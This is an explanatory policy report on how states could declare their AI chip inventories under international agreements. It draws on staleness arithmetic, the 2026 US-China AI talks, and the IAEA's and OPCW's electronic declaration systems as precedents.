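# Electronic and Near-Real-Time Declaration Systems for AI Compute Inventories

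## What a compute declaration is and why it goes out of date

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement to an inspectorate or another state of the AI computing hardware it holds. "Compute" here means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that house them. No state is known to make such declarations today. The idea comes from arms control, where governments have declared nuclear material and chemicals to international inspectorates for decades. It carries over to AI because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, whereas anyone with access can copy software.

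Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. The parties would first take an inventory of existing chips, either through self-reports that inspectors check by visiting and counting, or by monitoring the factories that make the chips. They would then monitor the chips with security cameras or with mechanisms on the chips themselves. The compute declaration is the self-reported part of the inventory. A state may lie in its declaration, and even an honest, exact one is badly out of date within months because the stock of AI chips grows so fast. Automatic reporting is the obvious remedy, but whether it could replace the signed declaration or only keep it current depends on the declaration's purpose.

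### Who declares what to whom

International agreements bind states, but companies own most of the chips, so a declaration would have two stages. First, the operator of a data center, such as a cloud provider, reports its holdings to a national authority, an office its government has set up for the purpose. The authority then checks the reports, adds the chips held by the armed forces and other agencies, and sends one declaration to the inspectorate or treaty partner. The operator reports under domestic law and the state declares under the agreement, so if a company forgets to report a hall full of chips, the foreign recipient has a claim only against the state.

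The United States had the domestic stage of declaration on paper from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when President Trump rescinded it. The order directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10^20 operations a second in a single data center, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips counting 8-bit operations (the low-precision arithmetic now common in AI). Companies were to report to the US government, which the order did not require to share the figures with anyone abroad.

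That threshold would probably be too high for an agreement between rivals, because a state that wanted to cheat could spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of, for example, 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. They think monitoring may have to reach even relatively small data centers, which would require many more operators to file returns.

### What a declaration would list

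There is no agreed template. A usable declaration would need at least these entries, all for one stated reference date:

- each site, with its location and operator
- the number of chips there, by type
- the site's power capacity
- the owner of the chips and, if the parties want it, the main tenant

A bare list of sites would be nearly useless, because sites differ so much in size. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates chip sales and data center capacity from company reports, customs records and similar evidence.)

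Chip counts without types are not much better. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, compares chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 and Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, to about 0.15, so one TPUv7 matches about fifteen H20s. The mix of chips also changes quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. It would be better for a treaty to require raw counts by model and leave the conversion to the recipient.

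A declaration includes power capacity mostly as a cross-check on the number of chips. An H100 has a rated draw of 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need 35 megawatts. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a whole facility draws about twice as much as its chips, which would be about 70 megawatts. If a state declared 50,000 H100s at a site with a 300-megawatt supply, the recipient would want to know what the other 230 megawatts or so were for.

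Ownership is the least clear-cut entry in a declaration. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions that cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a chip may be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. Unless the agreement specifies which state must declare the chip, two states may both count it, or no state may count it at all. The simplest rule is that the state where the chip is located declares it.

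### What makes a declaration good, and what automation could change

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. If a state has three data centers and accurately describes only two, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites and counting what is there. Testing completeness is much harder, because they have to look for anything the state did not declare.

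This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Few firms make the chips, and if inspectors knew how many had left the factories and where they went, undeclared chips would show up as a shortfall. Outside estimates are currently too rough for that. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it, so a state could declare only two thirds of its chips and still fall within the range. Estimates for Chinese chips are even less certain. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI gave 12,500 units with a range of 6,250 to 25,000, and warned readers not to take the range too literally.

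Timeliness is how soon after an event the recipient learns of it. It is separate from the other two properties, because a return can arrive within the hour and still be false.

In state attestation, an authorised official signs a declaration to confirm formally that it is correct and complete, and the state is answerable for it. If the declaration later proves false, the other side can treat that as a breach by the government rather than a database error. Engineers also use the word for hardware attestation, which is a chip's cryptographically signed report of its own identity and firmware (the low-level software built into it). A valid report is good evidence about that chip but not about chips that never report, and no government has formally confirmed it.

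"Automating" declarations can mean several things. It may only change how a declaration is sent, with the national authority uploading a file to a secure portal instead of posting a form. This saves retyping and catches some errors, but the contents are as old as before and the same official signs them. Automation may also change how often data arrive, for instance if a chip registry (a database of chips by serial number, owner and location) sends the recipient an update every week. An official could still sign for the whole record once a quarter. The radical version changes who vouches for the data, so that the recipient relies on signatures from machines instead of the word of a state. A proposal can include any one of these changes without the others, so an argument for weekly data does not by itself justify removing the official's signature.

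### How fast a declaration goes stale

Suppose a state's stock of computing power grows by a factor g each year and stands today at S. A declaration made a years ago, and perfect at the time, lists S × g^(−a). The share of today's stock that it misses is therefore

1 − g^(−a).

How quickly a declaration goes out of date depends on g, the yearly growth factor of the total stock of computing power. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures measure new additions, but when additions grow by a steady factor for long enough, the total stock comes to grow by the same factor. Because additions grew faster before 2024, old chips make up less of the stock than a steady 2.5 would imply, so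 the stock should be growing slightly faster than the additions. Other Epoch AI estimates fit this. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and an earlier estimate had total available capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Age of the declaration | Share missed at g = 2.5 | Share missed at g = 3.3 |
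|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 2% |
| One month | 7% | 9% |
| Three months | 20% | 26% |
| Six months | 37% | 45% |
| One year | 60% | 70% |

Just before it is replaced, an annual declaration covers less than half of the compute that exists. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Even if the annual growth factor g fell to 1.5, a year-old declaration would omit a third of existing compute.

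A declaration's age runs from its reference date, not its delivery date. If a state reports its position on 31 December and the declaration arrives at the end of March, it already omits 20% of the state's current compute. By the time the next annual declaration arrives, the data are fifteen months old and omit 68%. Better submission software could reduce the first figure a little, but reducing the second substantially would require more frequent data.

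The same formula gives the maximum age of the data for a given tolerance. At g = 2.5, the recipient needs data no older than about 20 days to miss at most 5% of the stock, and no older than about four days to miss at most 1%. The stock grows by a quarter of one percent in a day, so reporting a chip count more often than weekly adds little. Feeds that update every second would need another justification, such as showing what the chips are doing.

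The gap between a declaration and a country's actual stock can look smaller as a percentage than it would to a rival. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. According to the group's import data, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which implies stocks of very roughly 14 million and 2 million. If the American stock grows at the world's rate, a month-old declaration from Washington would leave out about a million H100-equivalents, or half of China's stock.

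The formula is crude. Real stocks jump when a large site opens. They also shrink as chips are retired, although Epoch AI, which does not deduct retired chips, thinks the effect on the total is small. The formula also misses transfers between sites, which leave the total unchanged but make two entries wrong. The total also depends on when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running. If installation took two months, about 14% of the delivered stock would be idle at any moment at g = 2.5, and two honest states would disagree by that much if one counted chips at delivery and the other counted them once they were running.

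Its largest assumption is that the declaration was complete when the state made it. Fresher data reduce *a* but do not correct for a site that was never listed.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No known international agreement requires states to declare their AI compute. The two largest AI powers have reached only a limited agreement, which concerns incidents.

On 20 September 2026, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Bessent said the aim was to move from opacity towards transparency. He presented the mechanism as a channel for communication and not as anything like a treaty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed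 an AI incident alert system to China*, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips. Those controls are the existing policy that most directly affects who holds which chips.

Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Their statements are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any enforcement or verification mechanism. She classes both as confidence-building measures,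 which are voluntary steps rivals take to try to lower the risk of accidental escalation, rather than as arms control.

An incident alert is a poor substitute for a declaration. A government sends an alert only when something has gone wrong, so in a year without incidents the other side would learn nothing about that government's compute. The alert channel might still be useful for declarations, which would also need a designated office at each end. But declarations would also need a duty to report, a format and a deadline, and the September texts provide none of these for compute.

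The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The report does not mention the incident channel. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Bessent's remarks in the Reuters report don't mention this, so it would be unwise to rely much on the phrase. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The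 presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the tariff truce is the main unfinished business.

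## How states report nuclear material to the IAEA electronically

Nuclear material declarations are the nearest precedent for compute declarations. Under safeguards agreements, states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had such agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors also rely on cameras and seals, but the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls bookkeeping "the fundamental safeguards measure" and treats the others as complements to it.

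### From the plant's ledger to Vienna

Suppose an enrichment plant in one country sends a cylinder of enriched uranium to a fuel factory in another. For accounting purposes, each plant consists of one or more material balance areas, zones where staff can measure whatever enters or leaves and count what is inside. The unit of accounting is a batch, here a single cylinder. On the day the cylinder leaves, the enrichment plant's accountant records its batch name, the weight of uranium and of uranium-235 in it, the date and the destination.

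The plant then reports the shipment to its national authority. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.34 Inventory change reports* requires plants to identify each batch, give the date, and name the sender and the recipient, all in computer-readable form. A plant that receives weapons-usable or enriched material from abroad fills in both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the form.

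Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, a company must report an export that contains as little as one gram of plutonium or uranium-235. The IAEA assumes a bomb could require about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so nobody can avoid the rule by splitting a dangerous quantity into small parcels.

The national authority checks the plants' reports, combines them and sends them to the IAEA. Some states report through a regional body. The European Commission reports for the European Union, and an agency called ABACC reports for Argentina and Brazil. When the cylinder arrives at the fuel factory, the second country reports the arrival in the same way, so the IAEA receives two governments' accounts of one movement.

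The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153 (1972), requires a state to report a change in its inventory within 30 days after the end of the month in which it occurs. If the cylinder leaves on 1 March, the report is due by 30 April. If a state always used the full time, the IAEA's records would be between one and two months out of date. For a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year, records that old would omit between 7% and 14% of the total.

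A small quantities protocol lightens the duties of states with little or no nuclear material, and 99 states had one in June 2025. Most use a revised version that still requires an opening inventory, which the IAEA prefers them to update at least yearly if anything has changed, according to *Forms and Templates*. Thirteen states had kept the original version, which suspends the opening inventory requirement, and the IAEA can no longer draw safeguards conclusions about them. A compute agreement would probably need a similar concession for countries with few chips, but it should still require a first declaration from them, because the recipient would otherwise have no baseline.

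### Three reports and a common code

The shipment of the cylinder goes into an inventory change report, which lists every change in what a material balance area holds, including movements in and out. Plants also stop, usually about once a year, to count and measure all their nuclear material. The count produces a physical inventory listing, which itemises each batch found, and a material balance report, which compares the count with the plant's accounting records.

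The comparison is simple arithmetic:

book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical inventory

If a plant began the year with 4,000 kg of uranium, received 600 kg and shipped 500 kg, it should have 4,100 kg. If the count finds 4,098 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Whether 2 kg matters depends on how precisely the plant can measure its material. Measurement error is most serious at plants that handle plutonium in bulk.

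The IAEA can check the reports against each other. If a factory forgot to report a shipment or invented a receipt, it would have less material at the next count than its records showed. For compute, the equivalents would be a running record of chips bought, moved and scrapped, and an occasional count of the chips in each data hall. A state that sent only the running record would never have to check it against the actual chips, and errors would accumulate from year to year.

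Every state has to write its reports in the same way so that a computer can process them. Code 10 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annexes each state negotiates to its agreement, sets out two versions of the reporting format. In the fixed format, a character's position in the line determines its meaning, so certain columns always hold the date as six digits. In the labelled format, a tag identifies each item. Both use short codes for the content, such as "SF" (shipment, foreign) for the cylinder's departure, "RF" (receipt, foreign) for its arrival, and "E" for enriched uranium.

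Plants often use their own codes, and each translation from one set of codes to another can introduce errors. American plants file a transaction report for changes and a status report for the balance, which correspond to the international forms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.33 Accounting reports* prescribes computer-readable versions in place of the old paper ones, so the data are digital before they reach the national authority, however they are then sent to the IAEA.

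### Matching a shipment with its receipt

The IAEA pairs each report of a shipment with the corresponding report of a receipt, a process it calls transit matching. If the exporting state reports a cylinder of nuclear material and the importing state doesn't, the IAEA can ask about that cylinder. Transit matching is one of the few ways to check from paperwork alone that states' reports are complete, but it fails if neither state reports the transfer.

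Software can match only some of the transfers that states report. Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016), in *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, put the IAEA's annual intake at about 900,000 transactions, including about 500,000 transfers within or between countries. Software matched about 95% of the domestic transfers but only about 25% of the foreign ones. This left staff to sort out more than 25,000 transfers a year by hand, because 5% would have gone unmatched even if every transfer had been domestic.

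The gap between 95% and 25% arises because one authority handles both ends of a domestic transfer and can correct a discrepancy before the IAEA sees it, while a foreign transfer depends on two authorities that may never communicate. Gilligan and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where officials from Canada, Japan, the United States, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate and the IAEA worked through typical reporting problems involving a fictional country. In one, an exporter gave the code of a foreign plant that had already closed permanently. In another, a country reported an export, but the ship returned two weeks later with mechanical trouble and its cargo undelivered.

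The participants' main advice was for the receiver to report the shipper's batch name and weights, and send corrections afterwards. If the shipper wrote 1,500 kg and the fuel factory's scale reads 1,499 kg, the factory first reports 1,500 kg, so that the software can pair its report with the shipper's, and then records a difference of 1 kg. But when the receiver copies the shipper's figures, a match may show only that both sides had the same paperwork, so the receiver also has to weigh the cylinder.

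*Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014) explains that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty report transfers voluntarily, while other states must report them within set times. One of the five may report a shipment that the other side leaves out, or may omit details that the software needs. The United States and China are both among the five, so a compute agreement that copied the nuclear rules for these states would have its weakest data on the countries where good data matters most.

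The IAEA lists unmatched transfers in a Quarterly Import Communication or a Semi-Annual Statement to the state, and the national authority is supposed to ask the plant what happened and reply. The IAEA also uses the results in its evaluation of the state. Some cases have stayed open for years or decades, and the older a case gets, the harder it is to resolve. The workshop's suggestions included a permanent e-mail address for these queries at each authority, direct contact between trading partners, and statistics on unmatched transfers in the IAEA's annual safeguards report, which would embarrass the slowest countries.

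Gilligan and colleagues concluded that inaccurate reports delayed matching more than late ones did. Faster delivery would have done little to help match a receipt that had the wrong batch name. Chips have an advantage because manufacturers already give them serial numbers. Two states that both reported the serial number would be much less likely to disagree about which chip had moved.

### Protocol Reporter and what it checks

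The three accounting reports cover little besides nuclear material. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, governments wanted the IAEA to know more about the industry around the material. The IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol requires a state to declare, among other things, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. In June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force.

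The first of these declarations is due within 180 days, updates are due by 15 May each year, and exports of listed equipment and materials must be declared every quarter, according to *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017). The IAEA supplies a free desktop program called Protocol Reporter to help states prepare the declarations. It released version 1.0 in 1999 and version 2.0 in December 2008, according to *Protocol Reporter Update* (Rialhe, Therios and Idinger, 2014). By 2014 version 2.0 was having trouble with 64-bit operating systems, and the IAEA was developing a replacement with the US Department of Energy.

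Protocol Reporter 3 came out in 2016, the date Kovacic and colleagues give. Kovacic helped write the software's specifications, and the 2017 paper describes a finished program and explains how states can request a copy. The IAEA's *Protocol Reporter 3* (2022), a page for a 30-minute online course, has the words "First released in May 2022", but they come at the end of a description of the training module and almost certainly refer to the module.

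Protocol Reporter 3 arranges information in three layers. An entry describes one item, such as a laboratory; a declaration groups entries of the same kind; and a submission is the package of declarations sent to the IAEA. *Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Requirements Specification (SRS)* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2014) requires the program to let users validate each layer and number the contents before exporting or printing the file.

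*Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Design Specification (SDS)* (Braden, Cain and colleagues, 2015) describes the rules built into Protocol Reporter 3. The main set of validation rules covers the model protocol, and further sets cover China, France, India, Russia and the United Kingdom, whose protocols differ from it. Other rules fill in the default reporting period for annual and quarterly returns and set how entries and declarations are numbered. The program also separates entries eligible for a submission from ineligible ones, and it can print a list of due dates.

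Version 3 was the first to divide the work between two kinds of user. A company or laboratory can draft its entries in "contributor" mode and send them as a file for the national authority to review and assemble. The people who know a site therefore don't need to understand the whole protocol.

This validation can catch errors in a completed form, but it cannot find a laboratory that nobody has entered. The program also has a ready-made "Nothing to Declare" declaration for states that believe they have no declarable activities. Kovacic and colleagues call the search for such activities one of the most daunting tasks a country faces. A government may keep careful accounts of the fuel in its research reactor and still not know that a university is studying the fuel cycle or that a private firm makes parts for nuclear plants.

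Their remedy is mostly desk research. The authority lists organisations that might be involved, searches their websites, the trade press and scientific journals at set intervals, and contacts the organisations it finds. A second program, the AP Declaration Helper, takes the user through yes-or-no questions to decide whether an activity is declarable. They advise the authority to record negative answers too, in case anyone later asks why it left something out. An authority looking for AI chips would face the same difficulty with organisations such as a university or a trading firm that owns a large cluster and has never heard of the agreement.

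### The State Declarations Portal

Until 2017, states sent their reports to the IAEA by post, fax or e-mail, or had an official deliver them by hand. Alain Rialhe, then head of the IAEA section that handles declarations, called the process "quite lengthy and labour intensive", according to the IAEA (2017). IAEA staff processed each report and sent comments back to the state, which could take several rounds. In May 2017 the IAEA launched the State DeclarationsPortal, a website that states could choose to use instead.

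The portal accepts nuclear material accounting reports, Additional Protocol declarations and the questionnaires in which states describe the design of their plants. In 2024 the IAEA added more categories, including replies to its letters. The IAEA also uses the portal to send states requests, acknowledgements, statements, and summaries of what it has received. Both sides can consult a log of past exchanges, which is useful when officials change jobs or when a state and the IAEA disagree about what one told the other.

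Only people responsible for safeguards information in their country and staff of diplomatic missions to the IAEA can use the portal, according to the IAEA's *State Declarations Portal (SDP)*. A new user needs an account on the IAEA's general login system and then applies for registration by e-mail. Everything that passes through the portal is encrypted, and the IAEA describes several overlapping layers of security. The IAEA is legally obliged to protect confidentiality, so it would have been hard to justify a portal less secure than a diplomatic courier.

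By the end of June 2025, 127 states had joined the portal, about two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The European Commission and ABACC had also joined. Some IAEA web pages still give older counts of "over 90" and "over 100". Many of the states that have not joined probably have very little to report, since many states have a small quantities protocol, so the portal's share of all reports could well be higher than two thirds. Some reports still arrive on paper, and in 2025 the IAEA was introducing document-processing software to help staff enter data from hard copies.

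It is unclear how much time the portal has saved. Before the launch the IAEA expected it to speed up processing, and the 2025 report describes it as faster and more secure than what came before, but there appears to be no published figure for days saved or errors avoided. Repeating the 2016 count of machine-matched transfers would be a good test. If the foreign rate had risen well above 25%, that would suggest better data, although training and better software at the national authorities would account for part of the improvement.

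The portal did not change states' legal duties. An official at the national authority still prepares and submits each return, and for Additional Protocol declarations Kovacic and colleagues describe a round of quality checks and government approval after the software has produced a draft. The deadlines are also unchanged, so a state whose plants keep perfect digital ledgers may still wait until 30 April to report a cylinder that left on 1 March, even though the upload takes minutes. Some plants give the IAEA more frequent information, for example through "mailbox" declarations that operators file before unannounced inspections, and the IAEA collects data remotely from its own sensors at certain sites. States had to agree to these arrangements separately, and using the portal does not commit a state to any of them.

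## How states report chemicals to the OPCW electronically

Most AI chips belong to private companies that use them for ordinary business, and in that respect AI resembles the chemical industry more than the nuclear industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare the relevant parts of their chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, process the declarations and use them to plan inspections. Article III of the convention covers declarations of chemical weapons, and Article VI covers peaceful industry.

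### What Article VI makes states declare

The convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while factories often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, set out the rules for each:

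| Category | Threshold | Main contents of the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Every permitted production facility | Detailed description of the facility, its past year and its plans |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Capacity, quantities, activities, and where the product went |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | Name, location and main activities of the plant |
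| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Name, location, main activities, and output within a range |

States have to reveal less about less dangerous chemicals. A compute agreement could follow the last row of the table for small data centers and have states report a range instead of an exact number of chips.

States also send national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, including how much they traded with each country. They must report on the past year within 90 days of its end. They must submit plans for the coming year by early October for Schedule 1 and by 1 November for Schedules 2 and 3. By the end of March 2026, 24 states had declared their 2026 plans for Schedule 1 facilities, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

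States must file some Schedule 1 reports before specific events rather than on fixed dates. A state must describe a new facility 180 days before it starts work, and both the sender and the receiver must give 30 days' notice of a transfer. Advance notice would suit compute well because, if a state had to announce a large data center six months before it opened, the recipient would know about the largest increases in the stock before they happened, even if states filed full declarations only once a year.

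### EDNA and its replacement

In 2008 the OPCW released the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities (EDNA), a free program for preparing Article VI declarations. Each national authority runs its own copy, which holds a database of the country's plants. Every year an official selects the plants the state must declare and enters their figures. The program can add these up to produce the national totals.

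Before submission, EDNA warns the user if figures contradict each other or if information required by the convention is missing. It also produces standard reports for checking the national totals. The OPCW expected these checks to reduce how often its staff had to write back for clarification.

The finished declaration is a file in XML, a text format that labels each item of data, much as the labelled version of the IAEA's Code 10 does. EDNA can convert between XML and an older format, CTFS. It can also check whether files from a state's own software follow the required format, so a country with a good database can keep using it.

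A state could also write to the OPCW for a CD with an XML copy of a recent declaration and load it into EDNA, which then filled in the details of every plant site. This saved a lot of typing, but last year's entries stayed in place unless somebody changed them. The risk of an outdated entry is small for a factory's address but large for the number of chips in a data center, which can double within months. A compute form should therefore pre-fill the addresses and leave the chip counts blank.

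The OPCW decided in 2018 to stop improving EDNA and released a replacement, the Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS), in February 2020. EDIS kept all of EDNA's features and added others, including declarations of riot control agents, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2021). States were slow to switch. In 2022, 24 still used EDNA, 24 used EDIS and five used their own tools, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2022). An inspectorate that changed its compute software would probably have to read both old and new files for years.

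Many states used no such software. In 2019, 53 of the 89 declarations that needed processing arrived wholly or partly as XML files, according to the OPCW's *Electronic Submissions of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2019). These 60% of declarations covered 96% of the plant sites and facilities, so the states that relied on paper had very little to declare. However, states declared only 14 of the 26 Schedule 1 facilities electronically. The OPCW does not explain why this share was lower, but a state with a single small laboratory gains little from a database and may prefer to keep its most sensitive declaration on paper.

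Some states sent both an XML file and a paper copy, and treated the paper as the "authoritative" version. OPCW staff then had to check one against the other, which removed much of the benefit of having the electronic file. A compute agreement should specify which version binds the state if the two differ.

### How SIX replaced the diplomatic pouch

EDNA produced a digital file, but for years states still had to deliver it by hand. An official copied the file to a CD, added a cover letter and sent both through the state's permanent representative to the OPCW. Many declarations contain classified information, and a Schedule 2 declaration includes a plant's capacity and the destination of its products, which would interest competitors. Until July 2014, states were authorised to deliver such information only in person. Most sent it by diplomatic pouch, which other states may not open, to their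 delegation in The Hague, and a diplomat handed it to the OPCW.

According to the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014), states that missed the declaration deadline often blamed "logistical difficulties" in getting the declaration to The Hague. Confidential information also occasionally arrived by ordinary post or plain e-mail, which was against the rules. The OPCW started work on a secure electronic channel in 2012, tested it with several states and opened it as SIX in July 2014.

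SIX uses pairs of cryptographic keys. Anyone can lock a file with a person's public key, but only the owner's secret private key can open it. A government names the officials who may use SIX and gives the Secretariat their public keys, with a short "fingerprint" for checking each one. To submit a declaration, an official signs the file digitally, locks it with the Secretariat's public key, logs in with a password and a second code, and uploads it. The system confirms the upload and, later, the download. A staff member then confirms by e-mail that the file opened correctly, copying the state's permanent representative.

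The official encrypts the file before uploading it, so an intruder on the portal would find only unreadable data. The risk is real, since Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's network in 2018. The e-mail that goes with a file is not encrypted, so officials must keep classified details out of it.

The digital signature identifies the official who sent the file. A state can still make its formal attestation in a signed letter, which SIX accepts as a scanned image. The OPCW doesn't ask for the paper original unless it has an operational need for it. SIX therefore replaced delivery by courier without much changing how states attest to their declarations.

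The OPCW classifies information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. From the start, states could send documents at any level, but each state chose the highest level it was willing to receive. The Secretariat sent only unclassified documents to states that did not choose. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) changed this in May 2025 by allowing the Secretariat to send registered users documents up to Highly Protected. Each state may now name four users instead of two, and the laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW can also register.

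The new terms also let the Secretariat use SIX to send one state's classified information to another, even if the state that supplied the information has never registered. A government that distrusts SIX can avoid submitting through it, but the Secretariat may still use it to share that government's data. Rivals negotiating a compute agreement would probably want to decide in advance whether to allow this.

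They would also want firmer guarantees than SIX offers. The OPCW provides the system "as a courtesy", may withdraw it at any time and accepts no liability for losses from its use. Some of the software belongs to outside suppliers whom the OPCW does not fully control. Under the 2014 terms, a state was not in breach if a technical fault in SIX delayed its declaration, but the 2025 terms contain no such clause.

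### How many states use it

By 21 April 2026, 69 of the convention's 193 members had registered for SIX, with 137 active users, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). The Western European and Other States group and Asia each had 26% of the users, Latin America and the Caribbean 23%, Eastern Europe 16%, and Africa 9%, up from 4% a year earlier. Since 2014, the OPCW had received 2,588 documents through SIX, most of them annual declarations and amendments to them.

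The OPCW counted 72 annual declarations on past activities for 2025, of which 42 (58.3%) had come through the Secure Information Exchange (SIX) system. A year earlier, 40 of 77 (51.9%) had. The share rose mostly because the total fell. In the 2021 round, states sent 38 declarations through SIX, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2021), so the number has grown by only four in five years.

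The 58.3% is probably also too high. The total of 72 matches the number of declarations that had arrived by the 31 March deadline, which suggests that it leaves out late ones. The previous year's figures also suggest a lower share. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 43 states had used SIX for their 2024 declarations by 31 May 2025. That was 46% of the 93 states that had filed by then, including those with nothing to declare.

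It is hard to show that SIX made declarations more punctual. According to the year-end edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), the number of late states fell from 39 for the 2012 declarations to 22 for the 2013 declarations, which were due before SIX opened. It was 8 for 2018, 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in the first weeks of the pandemic, and 21 for 2024. Kuwait's 2024 declaration arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. The OPCW counts a state as on time if any part of its declaration meets the deadline. A faster channel helps states that have finished their declarations, but late states may still be collecting data from their plants.

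### Why many states still use other channels

The OPCW's annual notes on SIX do not explain why some states don't use it, but OPCW documents describe several obstacles. The simplest is that SIX is voluntary. A state can register and still deliver some documents by hand, or return to hand delivery altogether.

Users report the most problems around the declaration deadlines, and most of these problems concern their accounts. Keys expire and officials change jobs, and someone who uses SIX once or twice a year may not discover a fault until the last week of March. In 2022 the Secretariat planned to check accounts before each round of declarations. Registration used to be harder, since a state could name only two users and had to return the form through diplomatic channels. The OPCW said the 2025 terms were meant to simplify registration.

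Habit and domestic rules probably matter too. A government that treats the paper copy as authoritative has to deliver it anyway. For a country with one or two plants, a short annual return may not justify setting up keys and training staff, although this is an inference from how few plants the paper declarations covered. Some governments may distrust the system's security, but there is no evidence of that in the OPCW's notes.

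### What the OPCW sends back

SIX also carries documents from the OPCW to states. In 2025 the Secretariat used it to send notes about transfer discrepancies to 44 states, about two thirds of those registered. A discrepancy arises when two states report different figures for the same trade. If one state declares exports of 40 tonnes of a chemical to a neighbour that declares imports of 25 tonnes, the OPCW asks about the other 15.

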